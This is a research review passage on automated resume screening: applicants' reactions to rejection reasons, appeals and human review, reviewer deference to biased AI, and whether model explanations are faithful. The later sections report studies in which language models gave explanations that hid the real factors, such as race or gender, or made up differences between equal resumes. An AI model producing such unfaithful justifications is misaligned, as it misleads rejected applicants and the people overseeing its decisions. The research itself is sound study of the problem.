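The reason raised the AI's ratings roughly to the level of a recruiter who gave none. It improved ratings of the decision's fairness and of personal treatment reliably more for the AI than for the recruiter. It raised the perceived fairness of the recruiter's decision by only 0.05 points, which could be chance. Malin and colleagues had expected a reason to help the recruiter more, since people might discount whatever came from a machine. Perhaps people assume that a recruiter had reasons even if she didn't write them down, but don't assume this of a chatbot.

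These gains started from a very low base. The highest average in the experiment was 2.32, well below the scale's midpoint of 3, for the fairness of the procedure when a recruiter gave a reason. Most people who received a reason presumably still thought the procedure unfair, though somewhat less so.

The scenario explains part of this, because the company ran the process badly in every version. The experiment shows how far a reason can repair a bad impression, but not what it would add to a process people had no other complaint about. Participants also only imagined applying, and the scenario involved a chatbot interview, which people may mind more than having software read their resume.

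The experiment tested only one kind of reason, a comparison with other applicants, and the comparison it used was unusually persuasive. Few people can easily picture themselves beating rivals with 15 years' experience and a record in senior management. An employer would find it harder to write a convincing comparison if the applicants it invited were much like the one it rejected.

Tian, Claudy and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Exploring the Role of AI Explanations in Delivering Rejection Messages*. Without any explanation, participants thought rejection by an AI was less just than rejection by HR managers and were less inclined to accept it. Explaining the outcome improved their reactions more than explaining the process did. This agrees with the experiments on advance information, in which describing how an AI works did little to help the employer and sometimes harmed it.

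### Which reasons people prefer

Malin and colleagues chose the comparison because of an earlier study of recruiting chatbots by Fleiß, Bäck and Thalmann (2024). That study indicated that explanations are best at overcoming people's aversion to AI when they refer to objective criteria and compare the applicant with others. Ana's comparison letter would be less useful to her than the breakdown or the counterfactual, because it would not help her find the error.

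The closest test of counterfactuals comes from lending. In Langer and Valera's *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (2024), 138 people imagined that AI systems at five banks had turned them down for a home loan. One rejection letter gave no reason, two named the deciding factor, such as insufficient monthly income, and two said that applicants would have a better chance if they increased their monthly income by 10% or asked for 10% less money. On a scale from 1 to 5, fairness ratings averaged 2.08 without a reason, 2.97 when the letter named the factor, and 3.29 when it told people what to change.

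These gains are much larger than those in the Austrian experiment, and the study design may explain some of the difference. Each participant read all five letters, so anyone who read a bare refusal soon after a detailed one would notice what was missing. Applicants in the Austrian experiment saw only one letter, as Ana would. Langer and Valera also point out that their advice gave people extra information about how the system worked, so people may have liked it because it helped them understand the decision, not necessarily because it gave them something to do about it.

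Useful advice can still annoy people. Participants thought asking for a smaller loan would be easier than earning more, yet they found the bank that suggested a smaller loan less attractive, presumably because they had a reason for wanting the full amount. An employer that advised a rejected applicant to try for a more junior post might get a similar reaction.

*Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) tested more kinds of explanation in a hiring setting, but its participants were onlookers rather than applicants. Each of 3,068 Americans read about one job applicant and a recommendation from either an AI or a human expert, with one of five kinds of explanation or none. A counterfactual and the results of an audit of the system each reliably made the AI seem fairer than no explanation did, but a breakdown of how much each characteristic had counted did not. As in the Austrian experiment, explanations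 affected ratings of the AI much more than ratings of the human. The effects were small, and the kind of explanation accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how fair people thought the AI was.

An audit result contains nothing about the individual applicant, yet it improved the ratings about as much as a counterfactual did. Onlookers don't need to correct a record or plan their next application, so they may only want to know whether the system is sound. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2022) in which explanations barely affected perceived fairness when the outcome was negative. That conflicts with the loan and Austrian studies, and it isn't clear why.

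Fairness theory does not easily explain the success of counterfactual explanations. The theory implies that employers should make a better result hard to picture, but a counterfactual explanation describes one. The two may be compatible if people care who would have had to act differently. Ben's letter about the certificate describes something he could do himself and gives him no reason to think the employer should have acted otherwise. Ana already has the five years her letter asks for, so she would see that the employer should have let her through. Her letter might make her angrier than a generic rejection would, but it would also give her the means to complain.

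Counterfactuals are also less reliable for job applicants than for loan applicants, because a bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard but an employer has only so many posts. Suppose a different payroll employer uses the same points but interviews the ten highest scorers instead of setting a cut-off. An applicant with five years' experience, two skills and the certificate scores 80, and the person in tenth place has 82. The employer truthfully tells him that a third skill would have brought him to 90 and earned him an interview. He learns the skill and applies for the next vacancy, but the person in tenth place now has 92, so he is rejected again. Langer and Valera warn that people who follow such advice and fail again may react especially badly.

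### Do reasons restore trust?

Malin and colleagues conclude that explanations from an AI can raise perceived fairness, which in turn can raise trust in the AI and the organisation. For this to hold for resume screening, reasons must make actual applicants feel more fairly treated, and that feeling must make them more trusting. The effect must also persist after repeated rejections and hold for the reasons employers actually send.

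The scenario experiments mostly support the claim about fairness, though Shulner-Tal and colleagues' result does not. Romero studied real applicants who had been rejected on their resumes, and the wording made no difference to them. His study was small and did not include comparisons, breakdowns or counterfactuals, so it doesn't refute the experiments. But no field study has shown that giving reasons makes applicants rejected at the resume stage feel more fairly treated.

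The evidence that fairness leads to trust is weaker. Malin and colleagues did not measure trust and rely on other research to link it to fairness. An applicant can accept that a company handled her rejection properly and still never want to apply there again. The study's closest measure of trust was willingness to recommend the company. When the AI gave a reason, the average rose from 1.49 to 1.86, which is still near the bottom of the scale.

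In Romero's survey, people who thought the decision fairer were also much more willing to recommend the company (a correlation of about 0.7), but the letters affected neither answer. People's general opinion of the company may have shaped both answers. If the same is true in the research that links fairness with trust, an employer could improve its fairness ratings without gaining much trust.

"Restore" also overstates what happened in the Austrian experiment. The AI that gave a reason was rated about as well as a recruiter who gave none, but lower than a recruiter who gave the same reason, for example 2.10 to 2.32 on the fairness of the procedure. Comparing an AI that gives reasons with a recruiter who doesn't is still realistic, since many employers give none. In a 1984 study that Bapna and colleagues cite, 30% of rejection notices contained no reason and another 30% stated that others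 were more qualified. But the comparison shows the benefit of giving reasons, which employers could get without AI.

Almost all of this evidence concerns a single rejection, while a job seeker may receive dozens. In the Indian experiment, people the company rejected more than once got the same message each time, but the analysis followed each person only from the first rejection, so it can't show whether the effect wore off. The phrase "closer matches" is polite the first time, but most readers will probably have recognised it as a template by the tenth.

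Specific reasons might become more useful as they accumulate. If five employers tell Ana that they recorded two years of experience, she can conclude that the problem is in her file, not with one careless company. If Ben gets a different reason from each of five employers, he can conclude that they want different things, which may be true but could make his search feel arbitrary.

The reasons given to an applicant can also be wrong. Participants in a vignette can't check them, because Mr Huber has no career outside the scenario, so a sensible-sounding reason is enough for the person playing him. Ana knows her own record, and if an email tells her that she lacks a certificate she has, she will rightly trust the software less. An employer that judged its rejection emails only by applicants' ratings would count this one as a failure, even though it was useful in exposing the error.

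Applicants may also not believe what they read. The University of Kansas's *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a study of nearly 250 people by Rebecca Baumler and Cameron Piercy. They concluded that hiring managers should not try to convince applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe it and may resent the attempt. By contrast, Köchling and Wehner's video improved ratings with similar claims, though the friendly face may have helped. Such claims also don't explain individual decisions. Ana could believe that the software was unbiased and still not know why it had rejected her.

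Ratings of letters also can't show whether applicants would prefer something other than a letter, so Wang and colleagues varied explanations alongside appeals, opt-outs and audits in their conjoint experiment. Even the most informative letter doesn't change Ana's score of 46 points. She now knows that the record is wrong, but if the email came from an address that nobody reads, she can't tell anyone who could change it.

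## Human review, appeal, opting out and audits

For Ana to get her interview, somebody has to open her original resume, see the certificate in the sidebar and correct the record. An employer can add human review to automated screening in several ways, and some would help her much more than others.

The employer first chooses who decides on applications. It can let the software reject applicants alone, or it can have the software screen first and a recruiter choose among those who pass, in which case nobody looks at Ana's application. It can also have the recruiter decide on every application and treat the score as a suggestion. That recruiter would see Ana's 46 points and might read her resume.

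None of these arrangements gives Ana anything she can do herself, but an appeal lets her ask a person to look again after a rejection. An opt-out lets her ask for a human evaluation from the start, though she would have little reason to ask unless she suspected that the software would misread her. In a bias audit, an independent outsider compares results across groups, such as the shares of men and women who pass, and reports on the system as a whole without reopening anyone's application.

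### What job seekers chose

A 2026 Greenhouse survey asked 2,832 active job seekers in five countries which legal rules they wanted for AI interviews. According to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026), 55% wanted advance notice, 52% wanted human review before a rejection and 48% wanted an explanation of what the AI scores. Respondents could choose several rules, so the percentages are weak evidence of which rule matters most to them.

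Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, about three quarters of whom said that an AI had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. Six features varied independently at random: who decides, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether the system offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal and an independent bias audit. For example, one system might let the AI decide alone but allow appeals and wrongly reject only 10% of qualified applicants, while the other had a person decide but wrongly rejected 30%.

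Respondents chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that didn't. The difference of 15.6 percentage points (0.156) is the effect of an appeal averaged over all the other features. The table gives this measure for each feature, with a sampling error of about 0.01 either way.

| Change to the system | Added chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
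| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 0.285 |
| AI screens first and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Respondents valued having a person make the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. They valued an explanation less than half as much, although they read only the words "meaningful explanation" and may have imagined a better one than Ana received. They valued the audit least, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, since its benefit is spread over whole groups and no applicant can use it to reverse a rejection.

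If the effects simply add up, an appeal and an opt-out together are worth 0.285. An employer that insists on automatic rejection could therefore offer applicants these two ways to reach a person and recover most of what it loses. But these averages combine how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it, so they don't show what a majority would choose.

### Whether an appeal is worth more when the software errs more

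On the instrumental account of fairness, an appeal should be worth more when there are more mistakes to correct. If its value rose in proportion to the error rate, an appeal with an average value of 0.156 would be worth about 0.08 when the software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and about 0.23 when it rejects 30%. That would be a rise of roughly 0.16, but Wang and colleagues measured a rise of 0.001.

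Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can't establish that nothing changed. A nonsignificant result can also mean that the study had too few people to detect a change. Before examining the data, they set 0.05 in either direction as the largest change they would consider negligible. They would conclude that a feature's value had held steady only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the change fell within that limit.

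The range for the appeal was −0.020 to 0.022 and for the opt-out −0.016 to 0.026, so both would have passed even with a limit of 0.03. The audit's range was −0.009 to 0.032, which passed only at 0.05. That limit is generous for a feature whose entire effect was 0.068, but the data also exclude the rise of about 0.07 expected if the value had grown in proportion to the errors.

People did not value human involvement more when the software made more mistakes. When the software wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, involving a person raised a system's chance of being chosen by 0.285. The gain was almost the same (0.289) when it wrongly rejected 20%, but only 0.239 when it wrongly rejected 30%, so if anything people valued human involvement less. The fall was not reliable under a different statistical model, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

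These results fit the relational account, but Wang and colleagues offer two other readings. Applicants may trust an employer's appeals less when its software errs often, which would offset the benefit of having more errors to correct. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the software is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Respondents read only that a human re-review was available, not how often it succeeded. They also had to decide for themselves whether the stated error rate applied before or after appeals. Anyone who took 30% as the rate after appeals would have had no reason to expect an appeal to lower it.

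Self-interest could produce the same flat pattern. A second look gives every rejected applicant another chance, including those the software rejected correctly. Ben, whose low score was accurate, might hope that a recruiter would like him. He wants the appeal only for its result, but its value to him hardly depends on how often the software rejects qualified people.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, similarly propose that people prefer human reviewers to algorithmic ones because they want control over the decision to improve their chances, and expect a person to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This correlation is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. Still, it means that the conjoint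 experiment is stronger evidence against one instrumental motive, the wish to have errors corrected, than against instrumental motives in general.

The experiment has other limits. The features came with no drawbacks, whereas an actual appeal takes effort and may fail, and opting out might put an applicant at the back of a recruiter's queue. Respondents had to pick one of the two systems and could not refuse both. They were paid the equivalent of about five minutes' work to make eight comparisons and answer several other questions, so some may have counted the attractive features without considering how an appeal and an error rate interact. All respondents came from Prolific and do not represent job seekers as a whole.

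Respondents also said they were fairly likely to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24 on a five-point scale), but they agreed less that such employers had a right to decide this way (2.85). Wang and colleagues conclude that an employer can't tell from the number of applications whether applicants accept its screening as legitimate.

### The same safeguards on loan decisions

An experiment on lending reached a different conclusion about human involvement. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee oversaw the algorithm, and whether Kim could contest the result. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was.

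The right to contest raised those ratings considerably, accounting for about 14% of the variation. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had some. On separate questions, oversight seemed to make the process look slightly less consistent and more biased.

The two studies described different roles for the human. In Kim's bank, an employee stepped in only when the algorithm's confidence in its prediction was low, so no employee would review most customers' cases. In Wang and colleagues' systems, a person made the final decision, at least about everyone who passed the screen. Their job seekers also compared two systems side by side, which makes a missing human much easier to notice, while Kim's participants each rated only one version. In written comments, 75 of Kim's 267 participants asked for more human involvement,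 whether or not their version already included some. So people may want a human in the process and still place little value on one who only checks doubtful cases.

The bank offered two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. In the other, a person not previously involved made a completely new decision from the information Kim had already supplied. The first would help Ana if she sent a one-column version of her resume. The second would help even with the original file, because a person reading the page can see the certificate in the sidebar. Participants thought the two were about equally fair as procedures, but found the human reviewer more ethical.

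Neither kind of appeal made participants feel that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second. They also rated Kim's influence over the outcome negatively, with or without an appeal. An appeal seems to do more to persuade people that the bank could correct a mistake than that it would listen.

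Yurrita and colleagues expected an appeal to be worth more alongside an explanation, since people need to know what to contest, but they found no sign of this. However, Kim exists only in the scenario, so participants couldn't check the bank's reasons against the facts, as Ana can. They were also onlookers rather than the people the bank had turned down.

In a 2022 study that Wang and colleagues cite, Lyons and others found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Job seekers may think differently, because recognising someone's promise seems to need a person more than checking an income does. People may also care more about who makes the first decision than about who reviews it. No study has varied both for the same applicants.

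### What reviewers do with a recommendation

People trust a procedure more when a person decides, so it matters whether that person improves the decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. They accept the algorithm's mistakes or override its correct outputs. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about using faulty software. The article is about governments, but a recruiter who just approves the software's recommendations could give an employer the same false sense of security.

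In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested deference to AI in resume screening. Their 528 online participants, who were not professional recruiters, each did four rounds of screening for jobs such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to read five resumes and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth had a resume written for a different job. Participants who left out the fifth applicant therefore had to pick more people from one group than the other.

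Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other rounds, a simulated AI recommended applicants evenly, with moderate racial bias, or with total bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked resumes, and they also tested the reverse bias. The table shows the results for the well-paid jobs.

| AI's recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Chance that participants picked mostly White applicants |
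|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Total bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Total bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without the AI, participants treated the groups alike. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted a little only when the AI always favoured one group. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants. Past hiring experience did not seem to help participants resist the bias, though few are likely to have had much.

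The experiment made it unusually easy to defer to the AI. Four of the five applicants had about equally good resumes, so participants who followed the AI were using it to break a tie. That is reasonable in any single case and harmful only when thousands of recruiters do it with the same biased tool. The experiment doesn't show that participants would have rejected a clearly better applicant on the AI's recommendation. However, in 15% of rounds they picked the unqualified fifth applicant, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers left those rounds out of the analysis, but these mistakes suggest how much a person can miss at about a minute per resume.

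Professional recruiters may also defer to AI. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were openly sceptical of AI could fall back on its advice when its recommendations were inconsistent.

The order in which a reviewer sees the resume and the AI's score also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in criminal cases with the help of a supposed AI. Its wrong advice distorted their judgments, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. An employer could therefore hide the score until the recruiter has read the resume. This wouldn't work if recruiters worked down a ranked list, because an applicant's place in the list would indicate the score.

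### Reviewers who intervene in the wrong places

A reviewer who uses her own judgment can also make decisions worse. In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), 292 participants, mostly university students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. For each student, they saw a short profile and a recommended prediction from either an algorithm or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

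The predictions were off by an average of 17.4 percentile points when nobody could change them and 18.0 when people could, so changes meant to improve the predictions made them slightly worse. Participants were not rubber-stamping the recommendations, since they altered 63% of them, but they altered the wrong ones. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller corrections to the worst ones. People who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in their predictions.

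Participants preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person in 66% of their choices, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust its figures. Keeping a human involved therefore seems to increase acceptance among both the people who use an algorithm and the people it judges, whether or not the human improves the decisions.

Sele and Chugunova note that their reviewers had the same information as the algorithm, which probably explains much of the result. If a student did far better than her profile suggested, a reviewer could not have known that from the profile. Even a conscientious recruiter who reads only Ana's parsed record is in the same position and would agree with the software. A recruiter who opens the original file has information the software lost, but neither this experiment nor Wilson and colleagues' tested how well people use it.

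### Applicants whom no person sees

A recruiter can't correct the software's wrongful rejections if she sees only the applicants it selected. Suppose 40 of 300 applicants are qualified and the software wrongly rejects 12 of them. However carefully she reviews the selected applications, she can't recover those 12. If she wrongly rejects three of the remaining 28 qualified applicants, the process will have rejected 15 of the 40. If she saw all 300 applications, she could rescue some of the 12.

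Yet Wang and colleagues' respondents preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens applicants first, human decides" by only 0.030, and the margin didn't grow when the software made more mistakes. Both labels contain the words "human decides", so respondents choosing quickly may not have considered which applications the human would see. They may also have applied the stated error rate to the whole process, including the human's decision, which would leave them little reason to care about the order.

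Whatever the reason, an employer could get about nine tenths of the credit for a human decision while letting software reject Ana without anyone seeing her application. Saying that a person makes every hiring decision would mislead most of the rejected applicants, even though a person did choose everyone hired. Surveys of employers can also leave unclear how much people are involved in rejections. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review, but "review" might mean a careful reading or a glance at a list of scores. The ICO's evidence from British employers is another reason to doubt such answers.

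Reading all 300 resumes would also take five hours at one minute each, which is much of the work the employer bought the software to avoid. The employer could instead have a recruiter read the applications just below the cut-off, but this would miss Ana, who scored 46 against a cut-off of 70. Parsing errors can put a strong applicant far below the cut-off, so reading a random sample of all rejections would be more likely to reveal them.

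### What audits and appeals can find

An audit can detect unfairness that a rejected applicant can't see. In Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), simulated screening with language models produced significant gender and racial discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. A Black man rejected by such a system can't tell from his rejection email that a White man with the same resume went through, and he might not think to appeal. Wilson and Caliskan point out that few laws require anyone to check for this discrimination.

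But an audit that compares groups would probably miss Ana's problem. If a fifth of men's resumes and a fifth of women's have two columns, a parser that scrambles the columns lowers both pass rates equally, and the auditor finds no difference. The auditor would also need the final decisions as well as the software's scores, since a recruiter may copy a bias in the recommendations or introduce one of her own. It would help to count how often recruiters overrule the software, because if they never do, they aren't really checking its recommendations unless the software is always right.

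An appeal, by contrast, can help only applicants who use it, and Green criticises review after the fact for putting the burden on the person harmed. Ana has to suspect a mistake, find out whom to contact and make her case, perhaps while applying for other jobs. Applicants who are used to challenging institutions will probably appeal more often, so even an accurate appeals process could favour them. And if all 290 rejected applicants appealed, the employer would have to read nearly every resume after all.

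Unlike routine oversight, though, an appeal gives the reviewer a specific objection to start from instead of a score. Ana can point out a fact that the software missed, such as "My certificate is in the left-hand column," which takes ten seconds to check. The reviewer then has better information than the software, an advantage that Sele and Chugunova's participants never had.

An applicant's chance of a useful appeal depends largely on what the employer first told her. A generic rejection gives her nothing specific to challenge. If the employer gave a reason that played no part in her score, she may spend her appeal disproving it, and a reviewer could agree with her on every point without correcting the actual error.

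## Whether the explanation is true

Most of the experiments on rejection letters could not show what happens when the stated reason is not the real one. The researchers made up both the rejections and the reasons, so there was no real decision for the reasons to misrepresent.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can be incomplete, omitting a factor that influenced the decision, or unsound, citing one that didn't. In the paper's example, a language model judged who was better qualified to be a nurse, an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was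 good at solving problems. It gave the woman 74%. If her age or sex raised that figure and the model wrote only about problem-solving, its explanation would be incomplete, though few readers would notice anything wrong.

When an employer scores applicants with a points rule, a breakdown of the points Ana lost faithfully explains her score, because nothing else went into the calculation. The breakdown is still wrong about Ana, because it repeats the errors in her record.

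A language model has no such list. It computes its answer from the whole text at once, using billions of numbers, none of which simply stands for payroll experience. When the employer asks for a reason, the model writes a second text that fits the resume, the job and the score. It learned from human writing, which is full of sensible justifications, so it can usually produce one whether or not that justification describes what drove the score. Anzenberg and colleagues' sample prompt has the model reason before it scores. The reasoning can then affect the score, but so can factors it leaves out.

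### Changing one detail

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so researchers change one detail of the input, run the model again and compare the results. Suppose a language model gives Ana's resume 75 points, but 65 when the resume also mentions a year of parental leave. If the model's explanation for the lower score mentions only her spreadsheet skills, the explanation is incomplete.

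To look for unsound reasons, the tester edits the resume to address a reason the model gave. If the reason was that Ana had never handled a large payroll, the tester adds a line about paying 4,000 staff and scores the resume again. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason probably didn't affect it. If the score rises, either the new fact or the extra line itself could be the cause, so the tester also needs to score a copy with an irrelevant line of the same length. Language models can score the same resume differently from one run to the next, so it is safer to score each version several times.

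Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on quiz questions. Small language models chose between several possible answers, each with a short profile, and named a fact missing from the profile of one they had ruled out. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact. When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added it to the profile. In a run with three models and 387 questions, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Among questions where only one of the two additions changed the choice, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Two further runs, one with other models and one with more answers to choose from, did not confirm this result. The stated reasons seem to have mattered some of the time, at least for small models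 answering trivia.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. But in one case it reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main factor. When the researchers changed the person from White and never married to Black and divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Explanations can therefore be informative on average and still mislead people in individual cases.

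### One resume, opposite reasons

Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the test to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed only the names and pronouns on 111 information technology resumes to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked language models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare description of the task, the models treated the groups almost alike. When the researchers added details from a company's careers page, or told the models to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

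The researchers then searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race and gender. A keyword search and a review by another model found none for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons at length before it answers and which chose Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender on 63 resumes, with no acknowledgment of either in its reasoning. The paper prints both responses in full for one of these resumes, from an applicant with about 20 years in military and government IT.

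| | "Tamika Williams (She/her)" | "Todd Baker (He/him)" |
|---|---|---|
| Government and military background | The core skills would transfer | Might not suit a technology company |
| Format of the resume | A minor flaw | Outdated, and a reason to doubt him |
| Modern technology | May not match the company's needs perfectly | No explicit mention, which counts against him |
| Decision | Interview | Reject |

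Either text would pass as a careful assessment. If the employer sent Baker his assessment in a letter, he would find little to dispute, since he did spend his career in government. He might reasonably conclude that he needed private-sector experience, even though the same resume got through screening without it under another name.

One pair is weak evidence, because a model may change its decision on a borderline resume by chance, and chance may account for some of the 63 changes. But chance would help each group about equally, so it can't explain a gap of 10 points. Karvonen and Marks also found where four openly available models represented race and gender internally, and shifted those representations to a neutral midpoint. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. That is good evidence that race and gender influenced those four models' decisions, although the researchers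 could not do the same test on Claude.

Asking for reasons also changed some decisions. With one company's details in the prompt, three leading models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, but showed no measurable bias when they reasoned first. The bias returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. If an employer tests its software without written reasons and then turns them on, the test results may no longer apply.

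### Whether the scores themselves are sound

An explanation can accurately describe how a screener reached a bad decision. Researchers call a screener valid if its decisions depend on the qualifications that matter for the job and on nothing else. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs of resumes. From 186 job advertisements they generated resumes that met the stated requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The right answer was known because the stronger resume in each pair had everything the weaker one had and more. Nine language models chose between the two resumes or declined to choose.

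When the resumes differed by three qualifications, most models picked the stronger one at least 95% of the time. When they differed by only one, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the resumes, while Llama 3.3 70B was right in only 44% to 50%. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a recruiter then reads both resumes. In a further test based on real resumes from Reddit, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average.

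The researchers also paired equally qualified applicants, where the valid response is to choose neither. Most models picked one anyway in more than 10% of pairs. The researchers read the justifications and found that models sometimes described the two as equal and then made up a difference, such as "better formatting" in a resume formatted much like the other. The paper doesn't count how often this happened.

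Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer models on 210 constructed resumes for 14 jobs in India. Among other tasks, the models filled in a checklist, marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The checklist looks much like Ana's points rule, and an employer could easily turn it into a rejection letter, but each entry is a model's judgment. When the researchers removed required qualifications, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the removals, depending on the model. A letter based on the weakest model's checklist would often credit an applicant with a qualification she lacks, and so wouldn't tell her what to work on.

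Roy and colleagues also had the models compare resumes in pairs. All four picked the stronger resume more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An applicant could therefore lose because her resume came first, and her rejection letter would almost certainly give some other reason.

### Which groups the models favour

Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models discriminate, perhaps partly because they tested models of different ages. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model gave yes-or-no answers on 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings. The applicants in each pair were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced White applicants 2.12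 percentage points more often. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment had found among human and automated screeners at 108 big American companies. The later models all either showed no reliable gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when training bias out of their models and have since moved closer to neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no reliable gap by race or gender. The claim of a reversal is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single model from 2023 and covers only models that answer questions. Wilson and Caliskan found discrimination against Black men when they simulated screening with models that match texts by similarity, so the two results can both be right.

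The direction of bias also depends on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public resumes, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Each resume's versions had the same work history, education and skills, but different names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases. All five models tested estimated higher salaries for the men.

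| Study | What the models decided | Whom they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Whether to interview, given realistic detail | Black applicants and women, by up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Whether to arrange a phone call | White applicants by 2.1 points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Whether to arrange a phone call | Nobody reliably, or Black applicants by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8 |
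| Castleman and colleagues | Which of two equal applicants to choose | White men least often, though GPT-5 hardly differed by group |
| Keita and colleagues | What salary to expect | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |

Some of the salary gap came from the descriptive phrases, because the researchers had used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with the same phrases for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models' written recommendations also described women as warmer and less forceful, largely because they repeated the phrases in the resumes.

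An employer's statement that its software has passed a bias test is hard to interpret unless the employer also gives the model tested, the test date and the question put to the model. Software that passes a test on interview decisions could still suggest lower pay for women, and the result may no longer hold after the vendor's next update.

### True reasons that don't help

Ben's low score was accurate, but he could also receive a letter that was true and still misleading. Suppose the employer tells him that he was rejected for lacking a payroll certificate. He earns one, applies again, scores 66 and is rejected again because the cut-off is 70.

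Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often this happens when a language model explains a decision made by fixed rules. The rules governed access to computer systems and eligibility for American benefits such as food assistance and public housing. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much money and also owned a home, either of which disqualified it. The model's explanation mentioned only the money. A family that spent down its savings and reapplied would be refused again because of the house.

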